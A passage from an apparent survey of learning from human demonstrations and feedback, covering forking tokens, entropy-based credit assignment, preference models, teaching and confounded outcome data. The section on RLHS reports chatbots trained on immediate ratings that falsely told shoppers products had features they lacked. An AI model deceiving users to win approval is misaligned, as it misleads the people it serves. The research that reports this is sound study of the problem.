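If the first token has probability p and the success rates after the two tokens are V₁ and V₂, writing the first token changes the success rate by (1 − p)(V₁ − V₂). When the model is almost certain to write "9", its success rate already reflects that, so writing "9" changes little, even though writing "8" would leave the success rate 80 points lower than writing "9" would. Similarly, a driver who went left 98% of the time would average 1.8 before the junction and 2 after turning left, although the roads differ by 10. To find out how much such a choice matters, researchers have to make the model take the alternative.

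The estimates are also noisy. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 completions, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000.

### Tokens and sentences that change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for *forking tokens*, single tokens that change the final answer. They gave GPT-3.5 about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token of each response, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 completions for each. This took about a million tokens per response. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

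The share of responses with at least one such change ranged from 0% for simple coin-flip puzzles to 63% for joining the last letters of four names, and was 27% and 30% for two sets of maths problems. Some forking tokens were unsurprising. In a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model named Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning, after which nearly every completion ended with Mia Sara. Other tokens looked trivial. In one maths problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Both were wrong, as the correct answer was 21, so a token can change the answer without improving it.

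In a later study with more samples, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens have little effect. They sampled 200 completions per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions, using two small models. The distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp changes. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens in smaller samples was noise. They have not tested whether this holds for larger models or open-ended questions.

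Developers can use such measurements in training. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's description of one of its language models, defines *pivotal tokens* as those that sharply change the chance of success. The developers find them with a binary search that repeatedly splits a solution into smaller parts. Every token the search finds is pivotal, but it can miss some if the success rate rises and falls along the way. The developers then train the model to prefer tokens that raise the chance of success over those that lower it. In their example, the pivotal token "negative" had a probability of 0.31, while many much less likely tokens were not pivotal, so unlikely tokens are not necessarily important.

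Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of whole sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 completions starting just after it and 100 starting just before it. From the second group, they kept only the completions in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little about the original's importance.

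Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps changed the final answers more than sentences that did calculations. But calculations had the largest effect in a simpler test, where the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues explain that an earlier plan may already have determined which calculations the model would do. The simpler test therefore finds where the answer appears, which can be long after the choice that led to it.

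### Whether uncertain tokens are the important ones

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that uncertain tokens are especially useful in training. They measured the entropy of over a million tokens that a model wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even split between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can begin a new line of reasoning.

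They then trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but updated the models only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this changed scores on two maths competitions as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | +5.21 points | +4.79 points |
| 32 billion | +7.71 points | +11.04 points |

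An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well when trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as when trained on all tokens. Training on only the other 80% made results much worse. In a separate test, making the model's choices less random hurt performance more at high-entropy tokens than elsewhere.

These results show that uncertain tokens matter as a group, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each one affects the answer. Training might also benefit from uncertain tokens partly because the model tries different options there. When the model always writes the same token at some point, training has no other outcome to compare.

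*TIDE* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a link. It scores each token by multiplying its entropy by a second measure, called deviation. This score identified important tokens better than chance and better than deviation alone. Disturbing the top 5% of tokens by this score reduced accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5%. But because the score combines two measures, these results don't show how well entropy alone identifies important tokens.

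*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests entropy against measured consequences. Its purpose is to improve credit assignment in reinforcement learning, which usually gives every token in a correct answer the same credit. Engineers can instead branch a solution partway through and compare the results. They can run only a few branches, and they learn little from a branch if the answer is already settled.

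The researchers took four models' solutions to competition maths and graduate-level science questions. At up to 128 line breaks in each solution, they sampled 16 completions to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. They then used each method of choosing branch points to select ten line breaks, and measured how well straight lines through those ten points reproduced the curve through all the estimates. Choosing points by entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks without looking at the content. In one solution, six of the ten points chosen by entropy were at places where every completion already gave the right answer.

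A better method was to ask the model for its answer at each break and choose the places where that answer changed most. Methods based on such shifts came first in all eight combinations of model and question set. Sixteen completions give noisy estimates, but the noise affected every method's target. The researchers also trained models using different branch points and compared their average scores on three sets of maths problems:

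| Where the training branches a solution | OLMo-3-7B | Nemotron-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 19.5% | 40.9% | 28.6% |
| Where the model's tokens are least expected | 20.7% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| Where its immediate answer changes most | 23.3% | 45.1% | 28.7% |

Branching at uncertain points slightly helped one model, slightly hurt another and made almost no difference to the third. The better method did not help the third model much either. In a separate check, two branches from the trained model reached the same answer 63% of the time, which left little to learn from comparing them.

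Entropy performs weakly partly because a model can be uncertain about wording when it is certain about content. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of choosing between "company" and "company's", where high entropy would wrongly suggest an important decision. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens involved in planning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning. The paper identified planning by the function of the words, not by resampling. Even so, its result shows how both sides of the debate can be right, because important choices can often be uncertain even if most uncertain choices are unimportant.

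Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate wording from content. They divide the vocabulary into connecting or formatting tokens, such as "so" and "wait", and everything else, which they call content. If s is the probability that the next token is a connecting one, then

H = H(connecting or content) + s · H(which connecting token) + (1 − s) · H(which content token)

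Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connecting word or the number 12. If it writes a connecting word, it chooses evenly between "so" and "thus". The total entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 + 0 = 1.04, although the content is settled. At another point, the model must write a number and is equally likely to choose 12 or 7, so the entropy is 0.69. Ranking the two points by total entropy would put the harmless choice of wording above the choice between numbers.

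In models trained on maths or on the reasoning of stronger models, connecting and formatting tokens made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. Ignoring these tokens would be a mistake, because a word like "wait" can change what follows. In one of these models, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of mutual information between the connecting word and the next content token, more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss.

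Uncertainty is also unevenly spread. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that paragraph breaks made up only 2% to 3% of positions but 18% to 35% of the most uncertain ones. It calls every break a "forking point" because of this high entropy, which alone does not show that the continuation affects the answer. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that the most uncertain tokens could cluster in one short stretch of a solution. Measuring entropy over whole sentences gave better branch points than measuring it over tokens, even when the uncertain tokens were forced apart.

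Entropy may be more useful for judging whole answers. In *REWIND* (2026), wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right answers to the same question in 88% of the comparisons. An engineer could use average entropy to decide which answers to check, but not to identify the token that caused a mistake.

### Confident choices with large effects

A model can also be confident and wrong. *TIP* (2026) studies *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The smaller model confidently writes some wrong tokens that the larger model could correct. *TIP* proves that a score based only on entropy cannot find these mistakes. Adding a measure of how much the two models disagree makes them detectable. The Go program KataGo provided a similar outside check on professional players.

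Resampling the smaller model alone would often miss such mistakes too, because the model would keep writing the same token. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead hides one token at a time and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. This can reveal the influence of a token that the model writes almost every time. But it measures the effect of removing the token, not of replacing it with the right one.

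All these experiments concern choices by language models, so they bear on human choices only by analogy. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but accidentally says "hole", will probably correct herself and continue with her story, whereas a language model might continue with a story about a hole. People often have a plan before they speak, so their small variations may affect the outcome less than a model's do. People may be more like the model when they make up a story as they go along.

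A model's next-token probabilities describe variation in one system in one exact situation, while films of nurses combine variation across different people, patients and days. The model experiments show that how much a choice varies does not always match how much it affects the outcome, but they cannot show how often this happens on a ward.

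## Comparisons, explanations and deliberate teaching

Besides driving as she normally does, the driver at the two-route junction can help a machine by watching two journeys and saying which was better, answering questions, giving a driving lesson or explaining what to look out for. Any of these could reveal the −10 at the end of the right-hand road if she knows about it and has it in mind. They are less reliable if she is thinking only two steps ahead, and most of them fail if she does not know about the −10.

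### What comparisons reveal

In the usual set-up, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers commonly assume that she adds up the rewards in each clip, a total called the clip's *return*, and chooses between the totals in the Boltzmann way:

P(prefers clip 1) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips, and β again sets how reliably she picks the better one.

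In theory, such answers can reveal more than any number of demonstrations. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if she compares every possible pair of clips, of any length, her answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. They do so because some pairs compare a single step with an empty clip, in which nothing happens. If β is 1 and she prefers the step with odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), its reward is 1. Potential shaping would change the rewards of single steps, so these answers rule it out.

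Theorem 3.9 shows that when a rater sees only complete journeys from a starting point, her answers can't rule out potential shaping if the potential is the same at every starting point. At the junction, she compares 2 for the left-hand route with b + 2 + z for the right, where b is the reward for turning right and z is the reward at the end of the road. The learner can work out that b + z = −10, but not whether the turn or the end of the road is bad. This is still better than the driving records, which seemed to show that b + z = 0 because the driver didn't consider the loss when she chose her route. The rater has seen the loss by the time she compares the routes.

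The learner finds out less about the rewards if the rater never makes a mistake. According to Theorem 3.10, her answers then determine at most the ratios between rewards, and in some environments only their order and whether each is positive, negative or zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why knowing only the order and signs can be too little. Suppose a safe option brings 0, and a gamble brings either a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The rater prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

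All three theorems assume unlimited answers from someone who judges each clip by its true rewards. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens if the clips have a minimum or maximum length.

### Clips that end before the loss

Suppose both clips start at the junction and stop after the second pleasant step.

| Clip | Return | Value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn and two steps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
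| Right turn and two steps | 2 | −10 | −8 |

A rater who judges only what she sees will rate the clips equal, however often someone asks her. A learner that knows she judges this way will correctly conclude that the clips are equally good and learn nothing about z. Adding her driving records wouldn't help. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data narrows down the reward if each rules out something the other allows, but here neither rules out any value of z.

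Short clips can be misleading even when every step of both routes appears in one of them. Knox and colleagues prove that for any fixed clip length, there is an environment in which an error-free rater's answers do not show which action is best. For example, suppose each clip shows one step, and a short road has a single step with a penalty of 10, while a long road has two steps with equal penalties. If each of those penalties is 4, the long road is better, with a total of 8. If each is 6, the short road is better, because the long road's total is 12. In both cases the rater prefers either step of the long road to the single step of the short one, so her answers are the same.

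Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips only by their returns. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the scrape incurs a penalty before the clips end, but most people would probably prefer the second.

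They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how much worse the behaviour was than the best possible behaviour. When each action has only one possible result, this is

regret = V(start) − (G + V(end))

V is the value of a situation if the driver acts as well as possible from then on. The junction has a value of 2, so the left-hand clip has a regret of 2 − 2 = 0 and the right-hand clip has a regret of 2 − (−8) = 10. A rater who followed this model would almost always prefer the left-hand clip. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers from such a rater, a learner can find the best policies, which the return model does not guarantee.

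The researchers tested both models on people who watched clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The loss measures how badly each model predicted these judgements.

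| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's preferences better, though neither model was very accurate. When the difference in return between two clips was held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few judgements to learn from, but both models did well with larger sets.

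But before the test, the researchers taught the raters the rules and the value of everything on the map, and had them drive the van themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people take account of consequences they know about. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes raters can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely when raters lack expertise.

### What the rater imagines next

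Ending a clip early may help a short-sighted rater who knows the road. The −10 is only one step away when the clip ends, so if she thinks about where each car is going next, she will prefer the left-hand clip, just as she paid the toll at the exit. A rater who doesn't know about the loss will still call the clips equal.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that the same applies to a language model's unfinished reasoning. A rater comparing two pieces of reasoning may prefer one if she expects the next steps to go well and the other if she expects them to go badly. Her judgement may therefore rest on a wrong prediction of what would follow.

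The learner has to decide whether she looked beyond the clip, and either mistake causes problems. If it assumes that she judged by regret when in fact she considered only the clip, it will infer from her even ratings that z is 0. This is the same false conclusion that the far-sighted observer drew from her driving.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the opposite mistake. Suppose someone comparing clips of two roads prefers the left one because she knows that the right one ends badly, beyond what the clip shows. If the learner assumes that she judged by the return within each clip, it will attach the loss to the part of the right-hand road in the clip. It will correctly avoid that road for now. But if the council repairs the end of the road, the learner will keep avoiding it, because it has learned that the beginning is bad.

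*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about changing raters' behaviour to fit the learner's model. This could prevent both mistakes, but asking a rater to judge by regret does not by itself tell her how the road ends.

Some studies let raters decline to choose. Knox and colleagues offered the answers "same" and "can't tell", counted "same" as an even split and discarded "can't tell". Without these options, a rater who sees no difference has to choose arbitrarily, perhaps by favouring the clip on the right of the screen. Researchers can cancel out the effect of that habit by swapping the clips' positions, but they still won't learn from the answers why she saw no difference.

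A "same" button doesn't explain this either. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, acknowledges that neutral answers probably reflect several decision processes. A nurse who rates the two arms the same may know that the patient's kidneys are healthy, or she may never have heard of fistulas. A "can't tell" button would distinguish these nurses only if the second realised she was missing something.

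### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to show people the results of a choice before they judge it. Developers of language models mostly collect judgements before people have seen the results. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that these methods still rely heavily on immediate judgements of single responses.

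Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that training a chatbot on immediate judgements can teach it to mislead its users. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that two of them did. The shopper rates the chatbot before the television arrives, while she is still pleased with the advice.

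In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the user does next and how it turns out, and the evaluator then rates the advice in light of that outcome. The evaluator in training was also a language model, but the researchers tested the finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the buyer's requirement, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

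| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the chat (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice.

Liang and colleagues explain that an evaluator without hindsight has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence her prediction by exaggerating. The simulator does not base its outcome on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. They argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

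That removes an incentive to deceive, but the rater still cannot see consequences the simulator leaves out. At the junction, even an uninformed rater could see which road was better if the simulator included the −10. If it stopped after two steps or had the wrong map, both journeys would look equally pleasant to her. In the shopping experiment, the researchers knew whether each purchase met the buyer's needs because they had defined every product's features, but nobody has such a complete description of how a needle affects a vein over six years.

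Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, waited for real events instead of simulating them. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots. If a related email later suggested that they might have acted on the advice, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. In two weeks it collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

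The fall in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant change among the five qualities the researchers report. An email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice, and some people changed their minds after checking other sources or thinking again. The study does show that researchers can collect later judgements in everyday life, but many consequences take longer than two days to appear.

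### When a machine asks for help

A machine could also ask a person what to do when it is unsure. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that does this. It considers many models of the demonstrator and asks for help when the plausible ones assign different probabilities to her actions. It gives each action no more than the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

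At the junction, this might work as follows:

| Journeys recorded | Plausible probabilities of going left | Goes left | Goes right | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 30% to 80% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Hundreds | 45% to 55% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% | 50% | Never |

The imitator stops asking because it has learned exactly how she behaves. All the models predict that she is equally likely to choose either option, so there is no disagreement to resolve, even though the choice makes a difference of 10. Asking earlier would not have helped, because the imitator asks what she would do, and she would answer with another arbitrary choice.

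This does not contradict the guarantee that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, they can limit its probability with the imitator in charge. The driver reaches the bad end of the road on half her journeys, so the guarantee does not apply to it. A commenter on the post raises the opposite worry, that the imitator might ask too often. If there are many wrong models and each fails on a different decision, the imitator may have to ask about every decision.

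*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about the *features* of a task, such as how close a cup passes to a laptop. When a feature varies across demonstrations, the robot treats the variation as a possible gap in the lesson, because a person may vary something she cares about when she has too much else to control. Calinon and colleagues' robot treated such variation as a sign that the feature did not matter.

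The robot's model of the demonstrator gives each feature two numbers. The weight θ is how much she cares about the feature, and β is how reliably her demonstrations reflect that. The demonstrations depend only on the product βθ. If β is 0, they look the same for every value of θ, so the robot cannot tell whether she neglected the feature or doesn't care about it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations of people who attended to that feature and people who ignored it. It then names the features she probably neglected, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations.

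Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of results. This gain was small but statistically clear. Without guidance, the extra demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.018. The reward also got worse, by 0.016, when people first watched the robot make its mistake.

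The researchers had told the participants all four aims of the task and reminded them before each round, so the experiment tested whether a question can redirect attention. A similar question about the choice of arm might remind a busy nurse about fistulas. A nurse who had never heard of fistulas would say that either arm is fine, and the robot would then have both her answer and her demonstrations as evidence that the choice doesn't matter. If every nurse used the patient's right arm out of habit, the robot would see no variation and would not ask.

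The robot also needs the right feature on its list. In some of the simulations, a language model shortened the list by removing features that a typical person wouldn't care about. That could help if the language model had information about fistulas, but it could do harm if the model removed the choice of arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose comparisons that draw a person's attention to neglected features.

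### Driving as a lesson

People behave differently when they are trying to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people move across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants just tried to score well, while others tried to show an observer which colours were safe. The teachers were more likely to make detours across several safe colours, which earned no extra points but gave the observer more information. Even an ordinary IRL method, which does not account for teaching, learned more from them.

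Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that she should not always act as she would alone, because a less rewarding action now may teach the robot enough to make up for the lost reward later.

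In the toll exit example, a driver who knows about the −10 would normally take the left-hand road for a total of 2. Her robot would see only left turns, which don't show how bad the right-hand road is. If the left-hand road then closed for ten days, a robot that thought a loss unlikely might drive past the exit each day and score −8. If she had once driven down the right-hand road and paid the toll, she would have scored 1 instead of 2 on that journey, but the robot would have learned that paying was better than driving on. It would then score 1 a day instead of −8 during the closure, a gain of 90 over the ten days.

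However, the game assumes that the person knows her own reward and can work out where her actions lead. Someone who believes that both roads are safe might carefully demonstrate both to show that they are. Teaching might help the short-sighted driver, if planning a lesson makes her think further ahead, but it can't help the uninformed one.

A robot can also mistake ordinary behaviour for a lesson. Suppose a driver makes two journeys, choosing at random between a left-hand and a right-hand road each time, and happens to turn right both times, as will occur in a quarter of cases. An observer must decide whether both roads are safe or the left-hand road is dangerous.

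| How the observer reads the two right turns | Chance if both roads are safe | Chance if the left is dangerous | Odds that the left is dangerous, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was just driving | 25% | 100% | 4 to 1 |
| She was giving a lesson | 5% | 100% | 20 to 1 |

The second row shows an observer who assumes that a teacher would usually show both roads if both were safe, and so takes the missing left turn as a warning. Both observers are wrong, since the right-hand road is the dangerous one, but the observer who thinks the driver is teaching is much more confident. If the driver happened to take each road once, that observer would conclude that she was deliberately showing both to be safe.

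Milli and Dragan (2019) found in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching tends to do more harm than failing to notice teaching. Even with data from people who were trying to teach, a robot that read the demonstrations as ordinary behaviour did better than one that read them as teaching, because people do not teach exactly as the mathematical model predicts. A machine that is unsure whether a driver is teaching should therefore usually assume she is just driving.

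### Saying what matters

A driver can also explain in words which choices matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations, which show how to do a task, with instructions about what is important. In the paper, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The arm may pass far from the laptop and close to the person in one demonstration, so the demonstration alone does not show which distance mattered.

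If someone adds "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the researchers randomly change the irrelevant numbers and penalise the learned reward if it changes too:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The learned reward was up to 15% better at telling good movements from bad ones than a method that received the instruction as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Deleting the numbers the language model marked as irrelevant worked poorly when it had marked the wrong ones, while the penalty let the robot recover from some of these errors.

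The language model can also clarify vague instructions. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer which object the person was avoiding. It found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time in a test with one relevant object per task. This method would fail at the junction because the short-sighted driver's routes do not avoid anything.

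Instructions can also mislead the robot, because this method treats whatever they leave out as irrelevant. If a nurse says "Keep the needle steady", the language model might mark the position of the needle as relevant and the choice of arm as irrelevant. The robot would then learn that the choice of arm doesn't matter, although the films alone didn't show whether it mattered. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that lets people correct the list of relevant features over several rounds, so they could fix the omission once someone noticed it.

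Asking the nurse why she used the right arm may not reveal the omission, since people give sincere but mistaken reasons for arbitrary choices. A more useful question would be what might happen to this patient if she used the other arm. She can answer "I don't know" without having to justify her choice.

### Who has to know the consequence

These methods can be sorted by whether they still work when the person has overlooked the consequence or never knew it.

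| Method | She knows the road but looks two steps ahead | She has never heard of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing clips that stop before the loss | Helps if she thinks about what comes next | Fails |
| Comparing clips that include the loss | Works | Works |
| Judging after a simulated outcome | Works if the simulator includes the loss | Works if the simulator includes the loss |
| Asking when models of her disagree | Fails | Fails |
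| Asking about a neglected feature | Helps if the question reminds her | Fails |
| Deliberate teaching | Helps if she plans the lesson further ahead | Fails |
| Explaining in words | Helps if she remembers to mention it | Fails |

The methods in the last column that work do so because someone or something other than the demonstrator supplies the ending. A spoken or written explanation can do the same, because the person who explains a task need not be the one who demonstrates it. A hospital could film its ward nurses to teach a robot how to find a vein, and ask a kidney specialist which arm to use. The specialist could add in one sentence what thousands of films leave out, provided the hospital realises that it needs to ask a specialist about the choice of arm.

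Because there is so little good data on needle damage, even the specialist could tell the robot which arm to spare but not how much harm using that arm would do. To find that out, someone would have to follow patients for years and record what happened to their veins.

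## Using recorded outcomes to find which choices mattered

If someone has recorded the long-run results of each choice, a learner can compare them without knowing what the demonstrator knew or wanted. This works especially well when the choices were arbitrary. The two-step driver's turns do not depend on what is at the end of the right-hand road, so they carry no information about it. If they also do not depend on anything else that affects the journey, her record is as good as an experiment in which a researcher tosses a coin to send each car left or right. Researchers call this kind of unplanned experiment a *natural experiment*.

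Suppose that traffic and weather also affect her journeys, so that the totals on each road have a standard deviation of 20, but the left-hand road is still better by 10 on average. The record contains 100 left turns and 100 right turns, with the total reward for each journey. The learner subtracts the average for the right-hand road from the average for the left. The standard error of the result is

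√(20²/100 + 20²/100) = √8 ≈ 2.8

The true difference is about 3.5 times as large, so about 94% of such records would show a statistically significant difference. An observer who ignored the outcomes and assumed the driver was far-sighted would conclude from the same 200 turns that the roads were equally good.

An even split gives the most precise estimate:

| Left turns | Right turns | Standard error of the difference |
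|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 180 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 198 | 2 | 14.2 |
| 200 | 0 | No estimate possible |

A driver who knows about a bad road and nearly always avoids it leaves little evidence of how bad it is. Calinon and colleagues' robot gave a choice less weight the more it varied across demonstrations, but a learner with outcome data needs that variation to measure how much the choice matters.

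A learner can test many choices on the same journeys, but this increases the risk of false alarms. If it tests 1,000 choices that make no difference, about 50 will look significant at the usual 5% level. Requiring a difference of about 4.1 standard errors would make even one false alarm unlikely. But with 200 journeys, the learner would then usually miss a true difference of 10. It would need about 400 journeys to find that difference most of the time.

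Fixed habits can also provide a natural experiment. If one nurse always uses the right arm and another always uses the left, a learner can compare their patients' outcomes to see whether the choice of arm matters. This works if the nurses are equally skilled and the hospital assigns patients to them without considering the patients' health.

### When the comparison is fair

Recording the outcomes and linking them to the choices can be the hardest part. Suppose one patient in 50 eventually needs a fistula, and fistulas fail in 30% of arms that nurses have punctured and 20% of arms they have spared. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 290 fistulas in each group. They would have to start with about 29,000 patients, follow them for years and match the ward's files with the surgeon's.

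The records also have to include both options. If every nurse on a ward uses the right arm, the ward's records cannot show what would have happened if they had used the left. Researchers could compare the ward with one where nurses use the left, but the two wards may differ in other ways.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. If the hospital records only whether the nurse filled the tube, both arms may look equally good even after a million blood draws.

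Finally, the choice must be unrelated to hidden causes of the outcome. *Confounding* occurs when something affects both the choice and the outcome. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) gives the example of kidney stones, whose size affects both which treatment a patient receives and how well they recover. A comparison that ignores size may favour the wrong treatment.

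Confounded choices can look arbitrary. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and rain lowers the total by 25 on either road. A driver who takes one road on 70% of wet days and 30% of dry days splits her journeys evenly between the two roads. But 70% of her journeys on that road are wet, compared with 30% on the other, so that road looks worse than it is by 0.4 × 25 = 10.

| True advantage of the left-hand road | Road she favours in the rain | Apparent advantage of the left-hand road |
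|---|---|---|
| 10 | Neither | 10 |
| 0 | Right | 10 |
| 10 | Left | 0 |

If the record leaves out the weather, a learner cannot tell the first two drivers apart and will conclude that the third driver's choice does not matter. More journeys only make it more confident. Recording the weather lets the learner compare wet days with other wet days and dry days with other dry days. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) warns that confounded records can be "uninformative and even misleading" about the effect of a policy.

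The demonstrator can prevent this by tossing a coin, and if she really has no preference, she loses nothing she cares about. Randomising is harder to justify in the blood-drawing example because doctors already suspect that needles harm the veins of patients whose kidneys may fail, so the choice of arm is no longer arbitrary for those patients. A hospital could more easily randomise the arm for low-risk patients, but few of them would ever need a fistula.

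### The AI Clinician

Intensive care units record both treatments and deaths, so they have been a natural place to try learning from outcomes. In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids given through a vein and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about how much to give and when. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* points out that some treatment decisions lead to fewer deaths than others, though the person deciding may not be able to tell which ones at the time.

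In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned a treatment policy from hospital records. The system sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and worked out which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses would most reduce deaths in each group (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). It made a new choice for every four hours of treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used survival after 90 days as the reward because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce long-term survival (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019).

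They also limited the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 groups, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This gives some protection against advice based on a handful of patients, but 5% is only slightly above the 4% that each of the 25 treatments would get if doctors chose them equally often.

The main danger is that doctors' choices are not arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained similar systems on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Their systems tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but the records included almost none who had received little treatment. The systems therefore rated the rarely tried option above the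 one with known bad results.

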